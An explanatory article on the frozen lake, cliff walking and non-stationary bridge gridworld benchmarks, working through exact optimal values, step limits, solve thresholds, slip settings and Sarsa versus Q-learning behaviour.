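# Frozen lake, cliff walking and the non-stationary bridge: what three small gridworld benchmarks test

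## The three grids and the terms needed to read them

Frozen lake, cliff walking and the non-stationary bridge are gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where a program, called the agent, moves one cell at a time towards a goal while trying not to fall. Researchers use them to test reinforcement learning algorithms, with which the agent improves its choices through trial, error and reward, and planning algorithms, with which it works out its moves from a model of the board.

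In frozen lake, the agent crosses ice with holes in it and often slips sideways. In cliff walking, the start and the goal lie at opposite ends of a cliff, so the shortest route runs along the edge. In the bridge task, the agent starts between two crossings and must pick one before it knows which will become slippery.

| | Frozen lake | Cliff walking | Non-stationary bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 × 4 cells, four of them holes (an 8 × 8 map also exists) | 4 × 12 cells, ten of them cliff | Start in the middle, a shorter crossing to the right, a longer one to the left, holes alongside |
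| Goal | Bottom-right corner, reward 1 | Bottom-right corner, with a reward of −1 for every step | Either of two end cells, reward 1 |
| A fall | Ends the episode with reward 0 | Costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start | Ends the episode with reward −1 |
| Slip | Each move goes as intended one time in three, otherwise to one side or the other | None by default | None at first; later, moves left or right can drift up or down |
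| Change over time | None, unless the experimenter adds it | None, unless the experimenter adds it | Slipping grows during the episode on one crossing or both |

The first two columns describe the default settings in Gymnasium, a widely used software library of test tasks, and the third describes the bridge in its original form. Frozen lake comes from Gymnasium's predecessor, the toolkit that Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) described in *OpenAI Gym*. The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* page, part of Gymnasium's documentation, credits cliff walking to Example 6.6 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) invented the bridge in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the three together in *Act as You Learn*. In *NS-Gym*,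 Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built them into a toolkit for environments that change.

An environment's name does not fully specify the problem. Brockman and colleagues promised a new version number whenever an environment's behaviour changed, so that old and new scores would never be mixed, but the number does not cover the settings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page, a user of FrozenLake-v1 can choose the map, the chance of slipping and the rewards, so two experiments with that name can pose quite different problems. Luo and colleagues penalise the agent for falling into a hole, which the default does not. In cliff walking, Keplinger and colleagues give a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, where the default gives none. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which variant produced it.

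### One cell of the lake

All three grids are based on the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state, and rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. On a grid, the state is the agent's cell. Standard frozen lake has 16 cells, numbered row by row from 0 at the start to 15 at the goal, and the agent has four actions, which are left, down, right and up.

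Cell 10, in the third row and third column, has ice above it (cell 6), below it (cell 14) and to its left (cell 9), and a hole to its right. If the agent chooses "down" on the default ice, it lands in cell 14, cell 9 or the hole, with probability 1/3 each. These are the transition probabilities for that cell and action. If it chooses "left", it lands in cell 9, 6 or 14 and cannot fall, because the agent can slip sideways relative to the chosen direction but never backwards.

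The reward is a number that the agent receives after each move. On frozen lake it is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, holes included. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many papers discount it, which means multiplying each later reward by another factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The shortest route across the 4 × 4 lake takes six moves. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets through in six has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and one that takes twelve has about 0.31. Without discounting, both have a return of 1. Sutton and Barto set a version of this as an exercise, in which a robot gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, and the student has to find out why it shows no improvement. The robot's undiscounted return is the same however long it takes to escape. Cliff walking favours shorter routes by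 subtracting a point for every step.

Episodes also end when time runs out. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, distinguish termination, where the agent reaches a state that ends the task, from truncation, where a step limit ends the episode. The limit on the 4 × 4 lake is 100 steps. Under the default rewards, an agent scores 0 if it falls into a hole or if it reaches the step limit without finding the goal. The average undiscounted return on frozen lake is therefore the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and it does not show how often the agent fell.

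A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in that state. The value of a state under a policy, written v(s), is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows the policy. Values in neighbouring states depend on each other, and the Bellman equation states how. For a policy that always takes action a in state s, it reads:

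v(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ v(s′)]

In words: go through every next state s′ that the action might lead to, add the reward for getting there to the discounted value of being there, and average the results by their probabilities. For cell 10 and the action "down" this gives

v(10) = (γ/3) × [v(14) + v(9) + 0],

where the zero stands for the hole, since the episode ends there and pays nothing. For "left" it gives

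v(10) = (γ/3) × [v(9) + v(6) + v(14)].

The second sum contains everything in the first plus v(6), which cannot be negative. "Left" also beats "up" and "right" by the same kind of comparison. So the best move from cell 10 is away from the goal for any discount factor above zero. This is because the three outcomes are equally likely, so choosing an action amounts to choosing which neighbour to rule out. The argument fails on less slippery ice. If moves go as intended with probability 0.7, "down" leads to the cell beside the goal with that probability and into the hole with probability 0.15, and the agent has to weigh one against the other.

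Solving one such equation for each of the 11 cells where the agent can act, with the best action taken in each, gives the best achievable value everywhere on the board. A computer does this almost instantly. Much of the appeal of such small grids is that an experimenter can calculate the exact ceiling for each version, meaning the best score any policy can reach, instead of guessing how much an agent can still improve.

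### Learning and planning

The calculation above used the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. It moves, sees where it lands and what reward it gets, and adjusts its policy. Exploration is difficult on frozen lake because every reward is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so it has to get there by luck before it has anything to reinforce. Brockman and colleagues recommend measuring both final performance, the average reward per episode once learning is over, and sample complexity, the amount of experience the agent needed to reach that performance. They emphasise sample complexity because, they argue, anyone with enough computing power can raise final performance.

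A planning agent has a model, which is either the transition probabilities and rewards or a simulator that reproduces them. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe the usual cycle, in which the agent searches through possible futures from its current cell, takes the action that looks best, and repeats the process from the cell where it lands. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the best-known method of this type, simulates many random futures and tries actions more often if they have done well so far. Such an agent only has to find a good action for its current cell, not a complete policy.

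The same grid therefore tests planners and learners differently. In frozen lake, a planner with a correct model does not have to find the goal by chance, because the model already contains it. A planner can still fail if its search is too shallow or too short to account for all the places where slipping might lead, or if its model is wrong. In default cliff walking, where the agent never slips, a planner has little to do beyond finding a route, while a learner has to discover the cliff by walking off it. Sharing a grid does not make a learner's score comparable to a planner's, because the planner starts with most of the information the learner has to discover.

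Some agents, such as Luo and colleagues' ADA-MCTS, fall between the two. ADA-MCTS starts with a model of how the board used to work, plans with it, and corrects it from experience as it acts.

### When the ice changes

A model can be wrong because it was never accurate or because the environment has since changed. The non-stationary bridge is named for the second case. In a non-stationary MDP, the transition probabilities or the rewards depend on time as well as on the state and the action.

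Keplinger and colleagues use a simple example on frozen lake. At the start of the episode, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. After its first step, the 0.7 drops to 0.4 and each 0.15 rises to 0.3. Cell 10 is at least four moves from the start, so the agent can only reach it after the change. From there, the probability that "down" ends in the hole is 0.3. A planner that still uses the original model will estimate it at 0.15, half the true risk, and more searching won't correct the estimate. The agent observes only the number of its cell, so it has to infer the change from its own slips unless it is told about the change. One slip is weak evidence, because slips were already fairly common before the change.

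Lecarpentier and Rachelson call a model of the environment at a single moment a snapshot. In the frozen lake example, a snapshot taken after the first step stays correct for the rest of the episode. On the bridge, the ground keeps changing, so even a perfect snapshot starts to go out of date with the next move. Their agent receives a new snapshot at every step but no forecast. It also has a limit on how fast the environment can change, which it can use to work out how bad things might get.

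Including time in the state formally removes the non-stationarity. Cell 10 at step 4 and cell 10 at step 9 are then different states, and the process is an ordinary MDP again. This works for an agent that can replay the same episode many times and learn what the ice is like at each step. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out, it is of little use to an agent with a single run, because that agent cannot explore future steps in advance.

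### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on these grids use the word "safe" for at least three different things, sometimes without marking the switch.

Safety can mean few falls while learning. Luo and colleagues use "safe exploration" in this sense. After the ground changes, their agent assumes the worst in places it does not yet understand, and becomes less cautious as it gathers data. Safety can also mean few falls by the finished policy, however many happened during learning. Luo and colleagues use this second sense when they remark that no policy on the bridge is entirely safe, since on their version of the board some risk of a fall remains whatever the agent does. Lecarpentier and Rachelson use a third sense. Their planner treats nature as an opponent and looks for the action whose result is still tolerable if the environment changes in the most harmful way the limit allows.

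An agent can have one of these properties and lack the others. In default cliff walking, a learner may fall hundreds of times and end up with a policy that follows the edge and never falls, because the ground is firm. That policy is safe only in the second sense. If the ground later becomes slippery, so that the agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability, each step along the edge carries a 15 per cent chance of falling.

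A low number of falls is also not an achievement in itself, because an agent can avoid falling without ever reaching the goal. An agent that always chooses "up" on the default frozen lake does this. It starts in the top row, which has no holes. Moving up leaves it in place at the edge of the board, and a slip only moves it left or right along that row. It therefore never falls, during learning or afterwards, however slippery the ice is. Whether this counts as safe in Lecarpentier and Rachelson's sense depends on the rewards, because their criterion is the return, not the number of falls. Under the default settings, the agent's return is 0, the same as if it had walked into a hole. Under the rules of Luo and colleagues, where falling into a hole is penalised, a return of 0 is better than a fall, so a sufficiently cautious planner may settle for it.

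## Frozen lake: reaching a goal when most moves slip

The default lake has four holes, marked H below. S is the start, F is frozen ice and G is the goal. The numbers on the right are the cell numbers.

```
S F F F       0   1   2   3
F H F H       4   5   6   7
F F F H       8   9  10  11
H F F G      12  13  14  15
```

On the default ice, two moves in three slip, only reaching the goal gives a reward, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves.

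An agent that stays in the top row never falls into a hole, but it also earns no reward. To find out how well an agent can do if it tries to reach the goal, it helps to first ignore the step limit and the discount. The value of a cell is then the probability of ever reaching the goal from there, and the highest achievable probability can be worked out by hand.

### Moving away from the worst neighbour

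Every cell has four neighbours, if a cell at the edge counts as its own neighbour on any side with a wall. As at cell 10, an action anywhere on the default ice only rules out moving to the neighbour opposite the chosen direction. The best action therefore points away from the worst neighbour.

No cell has a lower value than a hole, so an agent beside exactly one hole cannot do better than to move directly away from it. This gives an optimal move in seven of the eleven cells where the agent can act (1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 and 13), for any discount and any number of remaining moves. Cell 6 lies between two holes. The agent can rule out only one of them, by choosing "left" or "right", and the two choices are equally good. Cells 0, 2 and 14 touch no hole, so the agent has to compare the values of their neighbours.

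The resulting policy looks odd. In six cells (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14) the agent pushes into a wall. It moves away from the goal in cells 8 (up) and 10 (left), and in cell 6 it heads for a hole. Only in cells 9 and 13 does it aim at a cell nearer the goal. It makes most of its progress by slipping. From the start, it pushes left against the edge until a slip takes it down to cell 4, where it pushes left again until another slip takes it to cell 8 or back to the start.

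Cell 14 is the clearest case, because the goal is right beside it and the agent still pushes down into the wall. "Right" and "down" both reach the goal with probability 1/3, and both can leave the agent where it is. The third outcome of "right" is a slip up to cell 10, which has a hole next to it and cell 6 above it, while the third outcome of "down" is a slip to cell 13, which is a better position.

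### The ceiling without a time limit

Call the value of the start V. With the policy above, nothing can go wrong between the start and cell 9. The agent may drift back and forth for a while, but it reaches cell 9 in the end, so cells 0, 4, 8 and 9 all have the value V. The same goes for cells 1, 2 and 3, where the agent pushes up until it has drifted back to the start. The Bellman equations for the cells that matter are:

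v(14) = (1 + v(13) + v(14)) / 3

v(13) = (v(14) + v(9) + v(13)) / 3

v(9) = (v(13) + v(8) + v(10)) / 3

v(10) = (v(9) + v(6) + v(14)) / 3

v(6) = (0 + v(2) + v(10)) / 3

The first two equations give v(13) = (1 + 2V)/3 and v(14) = (2 + V)/3. With these, the third gives v(10) = (4V − 1)/3, and the fifth gives v(6) = (7V − 1)/9. Substituting these values into the fourth gives 17V = 14, so the start is worth 14/17, or about 0.82.

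The other values are also whole numbers of seventeenths, which makes them easy to check:

| Cell | Best action | Where the agent may land | Value | Check, in seventeenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Down | Goal, 13, 14 | 16/17 ≈ 0.94 | (17 + 15 + 16) / 3 = 16 |
| 13 | Right | 14, 9, 13 | 15/17 ≈ 0.88 | (16 + 14 + 15) / 3 = 15 |
| 9 | Down | 13, 8, 10 | 14/17 ≈ 0.82 | (15 + 14 + 13) / 3 = 14 |
| 10 | Left | 9, 6, 14 | 13/17 ≈ 0.76 | (14 + 9 + 16) / 3 = 13 |
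| 6 | Left or right | Hole, 2, 10 | 9/17 ≈ 0.53 | (0 + 14 + 13) / 3 = 9 |

The online notebook *FrozenLake-v1* gets the same figures by computer. It starts from random moves, calculates the value of every cell, and switches to the best action in each. It repeats the last two steps until no switch helps. The starting cell's value is 0.8235.

Episodes under this policy last about 49 moves on average, while the shortest route takes six. This average comes from the same kind of equation, with one move added at each step instead of a reward.

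### Why no route to the goal is safe

Under the best policy, the agent falls only from cell 6, which it enters only by slipping up from cell 10. Could a more cautious policy avoid both cells?

It could not, as working backwards from cell 6 shows. Every action in cell 6 can end in a hole. In cell 10, only "left" is sure to avoid a hole on the next move, and it can slip into cell 6. In cell 9, the only such action is "down", which can slip into cell 10. In cell 13 it is "right" and in cell 8 it is "up", and both can slip into cell 9. In cell 4 it is "left", which can slip into cell 8. In cell 14, every action can lead to cell 10 or cell 13.

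That leaves the top row as the only part of the lake where an agent can be certain of never falling, and the agent has to leave it to reach the goal. Even in cell 14, next to the goal, an agent that plays perfectly has a 1 in 17 chance of ending in a hole. From the start the chance is 3 in 17, or about 18 per cent. The argument that no crossing is safe depends only on which cells a slip can reach, not on how likely the slip is. Less slippery ice therefore makes a fall rarer, but some risk remains on any version of this map where the agent sometimes slips to either side.

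### What the step limit costs

With a limit of 100 moves, the value of a cell also depends on how many moves are left. The calculation works backwards from the end, when no moves are left and every cell is worth 0. With one move left, cell 14 is worth 1/3 and every other cell is still worth 0. With two left, cell 14 is worth (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 4/9, and cells 10 and 13 are worth 1/9 each. After 100 rounds, the value of the start cell is the highest success rate possible on the standard task.

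ZhiqingXiao (2021) ran this calculation in *FrozenLake*, a correction to the code of OpenAI Gym, and got about 0.74. The time limit therefore lowers the success rate by about eight percentage points. An agent that follows the policy from the table above falls into a hole in at most 18 per cent of episodes, so at least 8 per cent must end because time runs out.

The *Dynamic Programming* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates the probability that each of three policies reaches the goal within 100 moves. The probability is 0.730 for the policy that is best for a discount factor of 0.95, 0.045 for the policy that follows the shortest route as if the ice were not slippery, and 0.014 for random moves.

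A policy designed for discounted rewards and unlimited time comes within about a point of the 100-move ceiling because the holes already determine the best action in most cells. The objective can change the best action only in cells 0, 2 and 14, and it does so in cell 2. Without a discount, the worst neighbour of cell 2 is cell 6, so the agent pushes up to avoid it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the worst neighbour is cell 3, the far corner, because an agent that drifts in there takes a long time to get out. The agent then moves left to avoid cell 3, accepting a one-in-three chance of slipping into cell 6.

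Gym sets a threshold for many of its tasks, the average score at which an agent counts as having solved the task. Until 2021, the threshold for the 4 × 4 lake was 0.78. No policy can reach that average in the long run, so ZhiqingXiao proposed lowering it. The threshold is now 0.70, according to EnvPool's *Toy Text* page. Gym wiki's *FrozenLake v0* page set a higher threshold, an average of 0.9 over 100 episodes on slippery ice. That is above the ceiling with or without the step limit, so an agent could meet it only through luck.

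Luck also affects whether an agent reaches the 0.70 threshold. An agent that succeeds in 74 per cent of episodes will miss it in about 15 per cent of 100-episode tests, because its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 4.4 points. The *FrozenLake-v1* notebook finds the same optimal policy by two methods and tests it for 100 episodes each time, with averages of 0.77 and 0.70. A difference of that size between two agents, measured over 100 episodes, is therefore no evidence that one is better.

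### The larger map is safer

The 8 × 8 lake has ten holes and a limit of 200 moves:

```
S F F F F F F F
F F F F F F F F
F F F H F F F F
F F F F F H F F
F F F H F F F F
F H H F F F H F
F H F F H F H F
F F F H F F F G
```

This map is harder for an agent that has to find the goal by exploring, but safer for one that knows the map. The top row and the right-hand column contain no holes. The agent can keep pushing up against the top edge until slips carry it to the right-hand corner, then keep pushing right until slips carry it down to the goal, without ever risking a fall. Without a step limit, it is certain to reach the goal, so the highest possible success rate on this map is 1.

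Pushing against a wall is slow because it turns the agent's progress into a random walk. The whole trip takes 168 moves on average, which leaves little margin under the limit of 200. A good policy saves time by taking more direct steps where there is room. ZhiqingXiao put the best attainable average within 200 moves at about 0.91, when the threshold was 0.99. EnvPool gives the current threshold as 0.85.

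A count of falls means something different on each map, because any agent that tries to reach the goal on the small map will sometimes fall, while an agent on the large map falls only if it takes risks to get there sooner.

Gymnasium can also generate random maps. According to the Farama Foundation, these always contain a path from the start to the goal, but as the 4 × 4 map shows, a path does not guarantee that a safe policy exists. The best achievable success rate can vary widely between random maps, so an average success rate over many of them is hard to judge unless the experimenter has calculated the best achievable rate for each.

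### Less slippery ice

Experiments on changing environments usually vary p, the probability of moving as intended. The agent is equally likely to slip to either side, so the probability of slipping to a particular side is s = (1 − p)/2.

The careful policy changes only in cell 6. There, the agent survives "left" only if it slips, with probability 1 − p, and "up" only if it does not slip, with probability p, so "up" is better once p exceeds 1/2. In cell 10, "down" is now more likely to take the agent to the good cell below, but "left" is still better. At p = 0.7, "left" is worth 0.94 and "down" 0.85.

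Solving the equations again for each p, still with no discount or step limit, gives these ceilings. The last column shows how long the careful policy takes on average to reach cell 9 from the start.

| p | Chance of reaching the goal | Average moves from the start to cell 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.824 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 0.853 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 0.961 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.987 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 200 |

The risk shrinks quickly because, above p = 1/2, a fall takes three slips in a row. The agent has to slip right from cell 9 to cell 10, then up to cell 6, then left or right into a hole. The probability of this sequence is 2s³, which is 0.016 at p = 0.6 and 0.002 at p = 0.8. The overall chance of a fall is higher, at 0.039 and 0.003, because the agent may pass through cell 9 several times.

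The last column shows the opposite trend. The careful policy relies on slips to carry the agent forward, so it slows down as slips become rarer. With no slipping, the agent would push against the wall at the start forever. At p = 0.8, the agent needs 200 moves on average to reach cell 9, twice the standard limit for a whole episode, and in 62 per cent of episodes it has not reached cell 9 after 100 moves.

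The maximum success rate is 0.997 only if the agent has unlimited time. Within 100 moves, the policy that achieves this rate succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time, and a less careful policy does better. The less careful policy moves right from cell 8 towards cell 9, accepting a 10 per cent chance of slipping into the hole below. With unlimited time, it would reach the goal in only 87 per cent of episodes. But it gets to cell 8 after 30 moves on average and doesn't have to wait there for a lucky slip, so it succeeds in well over half of episodes within the limit. The best policy for 100 moves waits while there is plenty of time and takes the risk when there is not, but its success rate is still well below 0.997.

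Keplinger and colleagues test agents at p = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and end each lake episode after 100 steps, so the ceilings in the table are only upper bounds for their version. The bound is loosest at 0.8, which looks like the easiest setting. A cautious agent with a low score there may have fallen very rarely and instead run out of steps.

### The versions in use, and what a fall costs

The standard code originally had no setting for p. The Farama Foundation's earlier documentation lists a switch that turns slipping on or off, and p was always 1/3 when it was on. Researchers who wanted other values had to modify the environment themselves. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 1.2.1 of Gymnasium, released in September 2025, added "success_rate", which sets p, and "reward_schedule", which sets the rewards for reaching the goal, a hole and ordinary ice. The defaults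 are still 1/3 and (1, 0, 0), so older results on the default lake remain comparable.

The reward for falling into a hole makes the biggest difference. Keplinger and colleagues keep it at 0. Luo and colleagues use a penalty but don't state its size in their description of the lake. One of the planners they tested averaged −0.892, so the penalty must be at least about 0.9. Suppose it is 1, and compare two agents that each reach the goal in 70 episodes out of 100. In the remaining 30, the first agent falls into a hole and the second stays on safe ice until time runs out. Without discounting, both average 0.70 if the reward for a hole is 0, but with a penalty of 1 the first averages 0.40 while the second still averages 0.70.

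A cost can also change which policy is best. Take the default ice again, with no discount and no step limit, and let a fall cost c. An agent that sets out for the goal and plays perfectly gets there with probability 14/17 and falls with probability 3/17, so its expected return is

14/17 − 3c/17.

If the penalty for a fall is 1, this is 11/17, or about 0.65, and setting out is clearly worthwhile. If the penalty is 5, it is −1/17, and the agent does better to stay in the top row forever and collect 0. The break-even point is c = 14/3, or about 4.7.

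Below that point, the cost does not affect the best policy from the start. If the agent sets out and keeps trying, every episode ends at the goal or in a hole, so the policy that reaches the goal most often also falls least often. Above the break-even cost, the best policy switches abruptly from crossing the lake to never leaving the top row. The break-even cost rises steeply as the ice gets less slippery, to 5.8 at p = 0.4, about 25 at p = 0.6 and about 325 at p = 0.8. If a fall costs about 1, as the scores of Luo and colleagues suggest, an agent that knows how slippery the ice is and maximises its average undiscounted return should set out at every p they tested.

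With a discount, smaller penalties for falling matter too, because the agent is trading safety against speed. With a discount factor of 0.95 on the default ice, the best move from cell 2 is "left", despite the chance of slipping into cell 6. A penalty of only about 0.2 per fall is enough to make "up", into the edge, the best move instead.

Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged and limits the chance of a fall directly. In MASA's *FrozenLake Shielding*, a tutorial for a software library on safe reinforcement learning, holes carry a cost of 1 that is separate from the reward. A program called a shield uses the transition probabilities to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a hole eventually. The shield gives the agent a budget for that probability and adjusts any action that would exceed it. The tutorial sets the budget to practically zero and turns slipping off. A safe route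 to the goal exists under those conditions, so the shield need not stop the agent from reaching it.

On the default slippery ice, an agent under a strict limit on falls would rarely reach the goal. The break-even calculation implies that no policy can reach the goal more than 14/3 times as often as it falls. If an agent may fall in at most 1 per cent of episodes, it can reach the goal in at most 4.7 per cent. To achieve this, it would set out for the goal in about one episode in 18 and stay in the top row in the others.

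## Cliff walking: a short risky path against a long safe one

On frozen lake, the ice causes the falls. In standard cliff walking the ground never slips, and an agent that knows the board can cross it with no risk at all. The board has four rows of twelve cells, with the start (S), the cliff (C) and the goal (G) along the bottom:

```
. . . . . . . . . . . .    top row
. . . . . . . . . . . .    middle row
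. . . . . . . . . . . .    edge row
S C C C C C C C C C C G
```

The agent loses one point for each move, including the last one into the goal and any move into the outer wall, which leaves it in place. If it falls off the cliff, it loses 100 points instead and returns to the start, and the same episode continues until it reaches the goal. Sutton and Barto use no discount, and neither does the R version in R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP*.

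The agent has three sensible routes. The route along the edge row takes 13 steps: one up, eleven to the right and one down. The middle row takes 15 steps and the top row 17. The best possible return is therefore −13, as *QnRL* (2026) reports. This figure depends on the version of the task. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) cites the same textbook example but gives a best return of −11, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard board.

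A planner with a correct model would take the edge route. Sutton and Barto use the gridworld to compare two learning algorithms whose agents sometimes move at random.

### Sarsa and Q-learning

Both algorithms keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each cell s. The entry estimates the return the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action in that cell. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest entry. With a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks one of the four actions at random, so it keeps trying alternatives. This rule is called ε-greedy, and the textbook example sets ε to 0.1.

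Suppose the agent takes action a in cell s, receives reward r and lands in cell s′. Q-learning then corrects the entry as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry for the new cell, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Sarsa uses almost the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

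The difference is a′, the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. Sarsa is named after the state, action, reward, state and action used in each update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to Rummery and Niranjan in 1994 and describes it as on-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of always choosing the best action, whatever the agent does.

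Suppose an agent on the edge row moves right into a cell seven steps from the goal. Assume for simplicity that the table already holds the correct values for an agent that makes no random moves. The best entry in the new cell is −7, for "right". The entry for "down" is −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning always uses −7. Sarsa also uses −7 most of the time, but in one update out of 40 the agent's next action is a random "down" and Sarsa uses −113, which lowers its estimate by about 2.7 points on average.

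Ten cells in the edge row lie directly above the cliff, and avoiding them by moving up a row adds two steps. Sarsa therefore learns to leave the edge, while Q-learning learns to follow it.

### What the random moves cost

With ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance at each step of picking any given one of the four actions at random. On the edge route, a random move can take it off the cliff from eleven cells, by going right from the start or down from any of the other ten. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.975¹¹, or 0.757, so about 24 per cent of attempts end in a fall.

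After a fall the agent starts again, and the next attempt has the same 24 per cent risk. An episode therefore contains 0.243/0.757, or 0.32, falls on average, which lower the return by 32 points. The 13 steps of the route, the steps lost in failed attempts and a few random detours bring the expected return down to around −50. The table gives the results of solving the Bellman equations with the random moves included.

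| Route | Return with no random moves | Attempts that end in a fall, ε = 0.1 | Expected return, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge row | −13 | 24% | −46 to −52 |
| Middle row | −15 | 3–4% | about −21 |
| Top row | −17 | about 3% | about −22 |

The edge row has a range because a random step up leaves the agent with two equally short routes to the goal. It can drop back to the edge or continue along the middle row, which is safer.

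These figures agree fairly well with the graph in Sutton and Barto's Example 6.6, where Q-learning settles at around −50 per episode and Sarsa at around −25. Sarsa scores a few points below what the higher routes allow, probably in part because it keeps adjusting its table after every move, so a single unlucky fall can distort its route for a while. Sutton and Barto describe Sarsa's route as a longer path through the upper part of the grid. By the calculation above, the middle row is better than the other higher route by only about a point, a difference that a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss.

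Most of the remaining risk on the higher routes comes from the start cell. Every route includes it, and a random "right" there leads into the cliff.

More exploration makes the path along the edge much riskier. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same two routes for agents that act at random 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, by the same calculation, about 58 per cent of attempts along the edge end in a fall.

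An off-policy algorithm can also learn to stay away from the cliff edge. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compares three learners at ε = 0.1. Expected Sarsa, one of the three, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the average over all four next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. Every update therefore accounts for the risk of a random "down", whether or not one occurs, and Expected Sarsa quickly learned to avoid the cliff. The paper's own algorithm, G-learning, is off-policy but avoided the cliff even better, because its early updates favour paths far from the edge.

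### When the random moves fade

The danger on the standard board comes entirely from the agent's own exploration. If the agent stops exploring, the edge becomes safe and Q-learning overtakes Sarsa. The Q-learning agent then scores −13, while an agent that stops learning when it stops exploring, and keeps the route Sarsa taught it, scores −15 or −17. The neuroscience introduction mentions that researchers often train Q-learning with random moves and then test it without them. Which algorithm does better therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures returns during training or afterwards.

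Experimenters can also reduce ε gradually while the agent learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the exploring policy if ε stays fixed, but to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every cell infinitely often while its policy becomes greedy in the limit. Under such a schedule, Sarsa also learns the short path along the cliff edge.

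The edge becomes the better route only late in training, when ε falls below about 0.8 per cent. For small ε, walking along the ten edge cells loses about 260 × ε more points than walking along the middle row, mostly through falls, while the middle row takes two extra steps. One of the schedules in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* sets ε to one over the square root of the number of visits to a cell, so a cell's exploration rate falls below 0.8 per cent only after about 16,000 visits. Q-learning and the variants tested in the paper all had higher returns with this schedule than with a constant ε of 0.1, and the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared.

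Reducing exploration over time doesn't help an agent that must keep exploring, for instance because the environment might change. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) treats this as a separate problem. It looks for the best policy for an agent that will keep making a fixed share of its moves at random, and tests its algorithms on a variant of the cliff. On the standard board with ε = 0.1, that policy follows the middle row.

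### Slippery ground, and a policy that never falls

Version 1 of Gymnasium's cliff walking added an optional slippery mode. EnvPool lists it as a separate task, CliffWalkingSlippery-v1, with the same slip rule as the default lake. Luo and colleagues had to build their own slippery version because the standard environment was still deterministic. In their version, slips also go only to the sides, but the experimenter can choose the probability p.

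Unlike the 4 × 4 lake, the cliff has a safe crossing, as long as slips only go at right angles to the chosen move. At the start, the agent presses left into the wall and stays where it is until a slip up takes it to the edge row. There it presses up, so that a slip can only move it along the row. On the two higher rows it presses right. In the last column it presses right on every row, into the wall, until slips carry it down to the goal. No action in this policy can lead into the cliff, and without a step limit the agent is certain to reach the goal.

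On Gymnasium's slippery ground, where all three outcomes are equally likely, the best policy avoids every fall. As on the lake, choosing an action only rules out a move in the opposite direction. Falling is worse than landing in any other neighbouring cell, because it sends the agent back to the start and loses it 100 points. When the agent is next to the cliff, it should therefore choose the action that points directly away from it. The policy above, with small adjustments in the first column, is the best one. It takes about 65 steps on average, so the best possible average return is about −65, compared with −13 on firm ground.

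On less slippery ground the policy is still safe, but it loses time wherever the agent waits for a slip. In the last column the agent can avoid the wait by pressing down, which is just as safe, because a slip then only moves it along its row. At the start, an agent that wants to avoid all risk has to wait for a slip to carry it up. With s again the probability of slipping to a particular side, this takes 1/s moves on average. The alternative is to press up and risk slipping right into the cliff, which costs 1 + 101s/p points on average before the agent gets away. With the standard rewards, the two compare as follows:

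| p | Average cost of leaving the start by pressing left | Average cost by pressing up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 102 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 77 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 13.6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 6.6 |

Up to p = 0.83, waiting gives a higher average return than pressing up. At p = 0.8, an agent that waits at the start and presses down in the last column takes about 29 steps to cross, 10 of them at the start. At p = 0.9, an agent that maximises its average return presses up, which gives it a 5 per cent chance of falling before it gets away from the start. Waiting would avoid that risk, but the extra steps would lower the average return more than the falls do.

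Walking along the edge row is worthwhile only if the chance of slipping down is below about 0.2 per cent per step, which means p above 0.996. The shortest route would therefore be a poor choice under the standard rewards at every slippery setting that Luo and colleagues tested, from 0.4 to 0.9.

### Slips in any direction

Keplinger and colleagues use a third slip rule. The agent doesn't slip on the first step of an episode. After that, the probability of moving as intended drops to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, and the agent can slip backwards as well as sideways.

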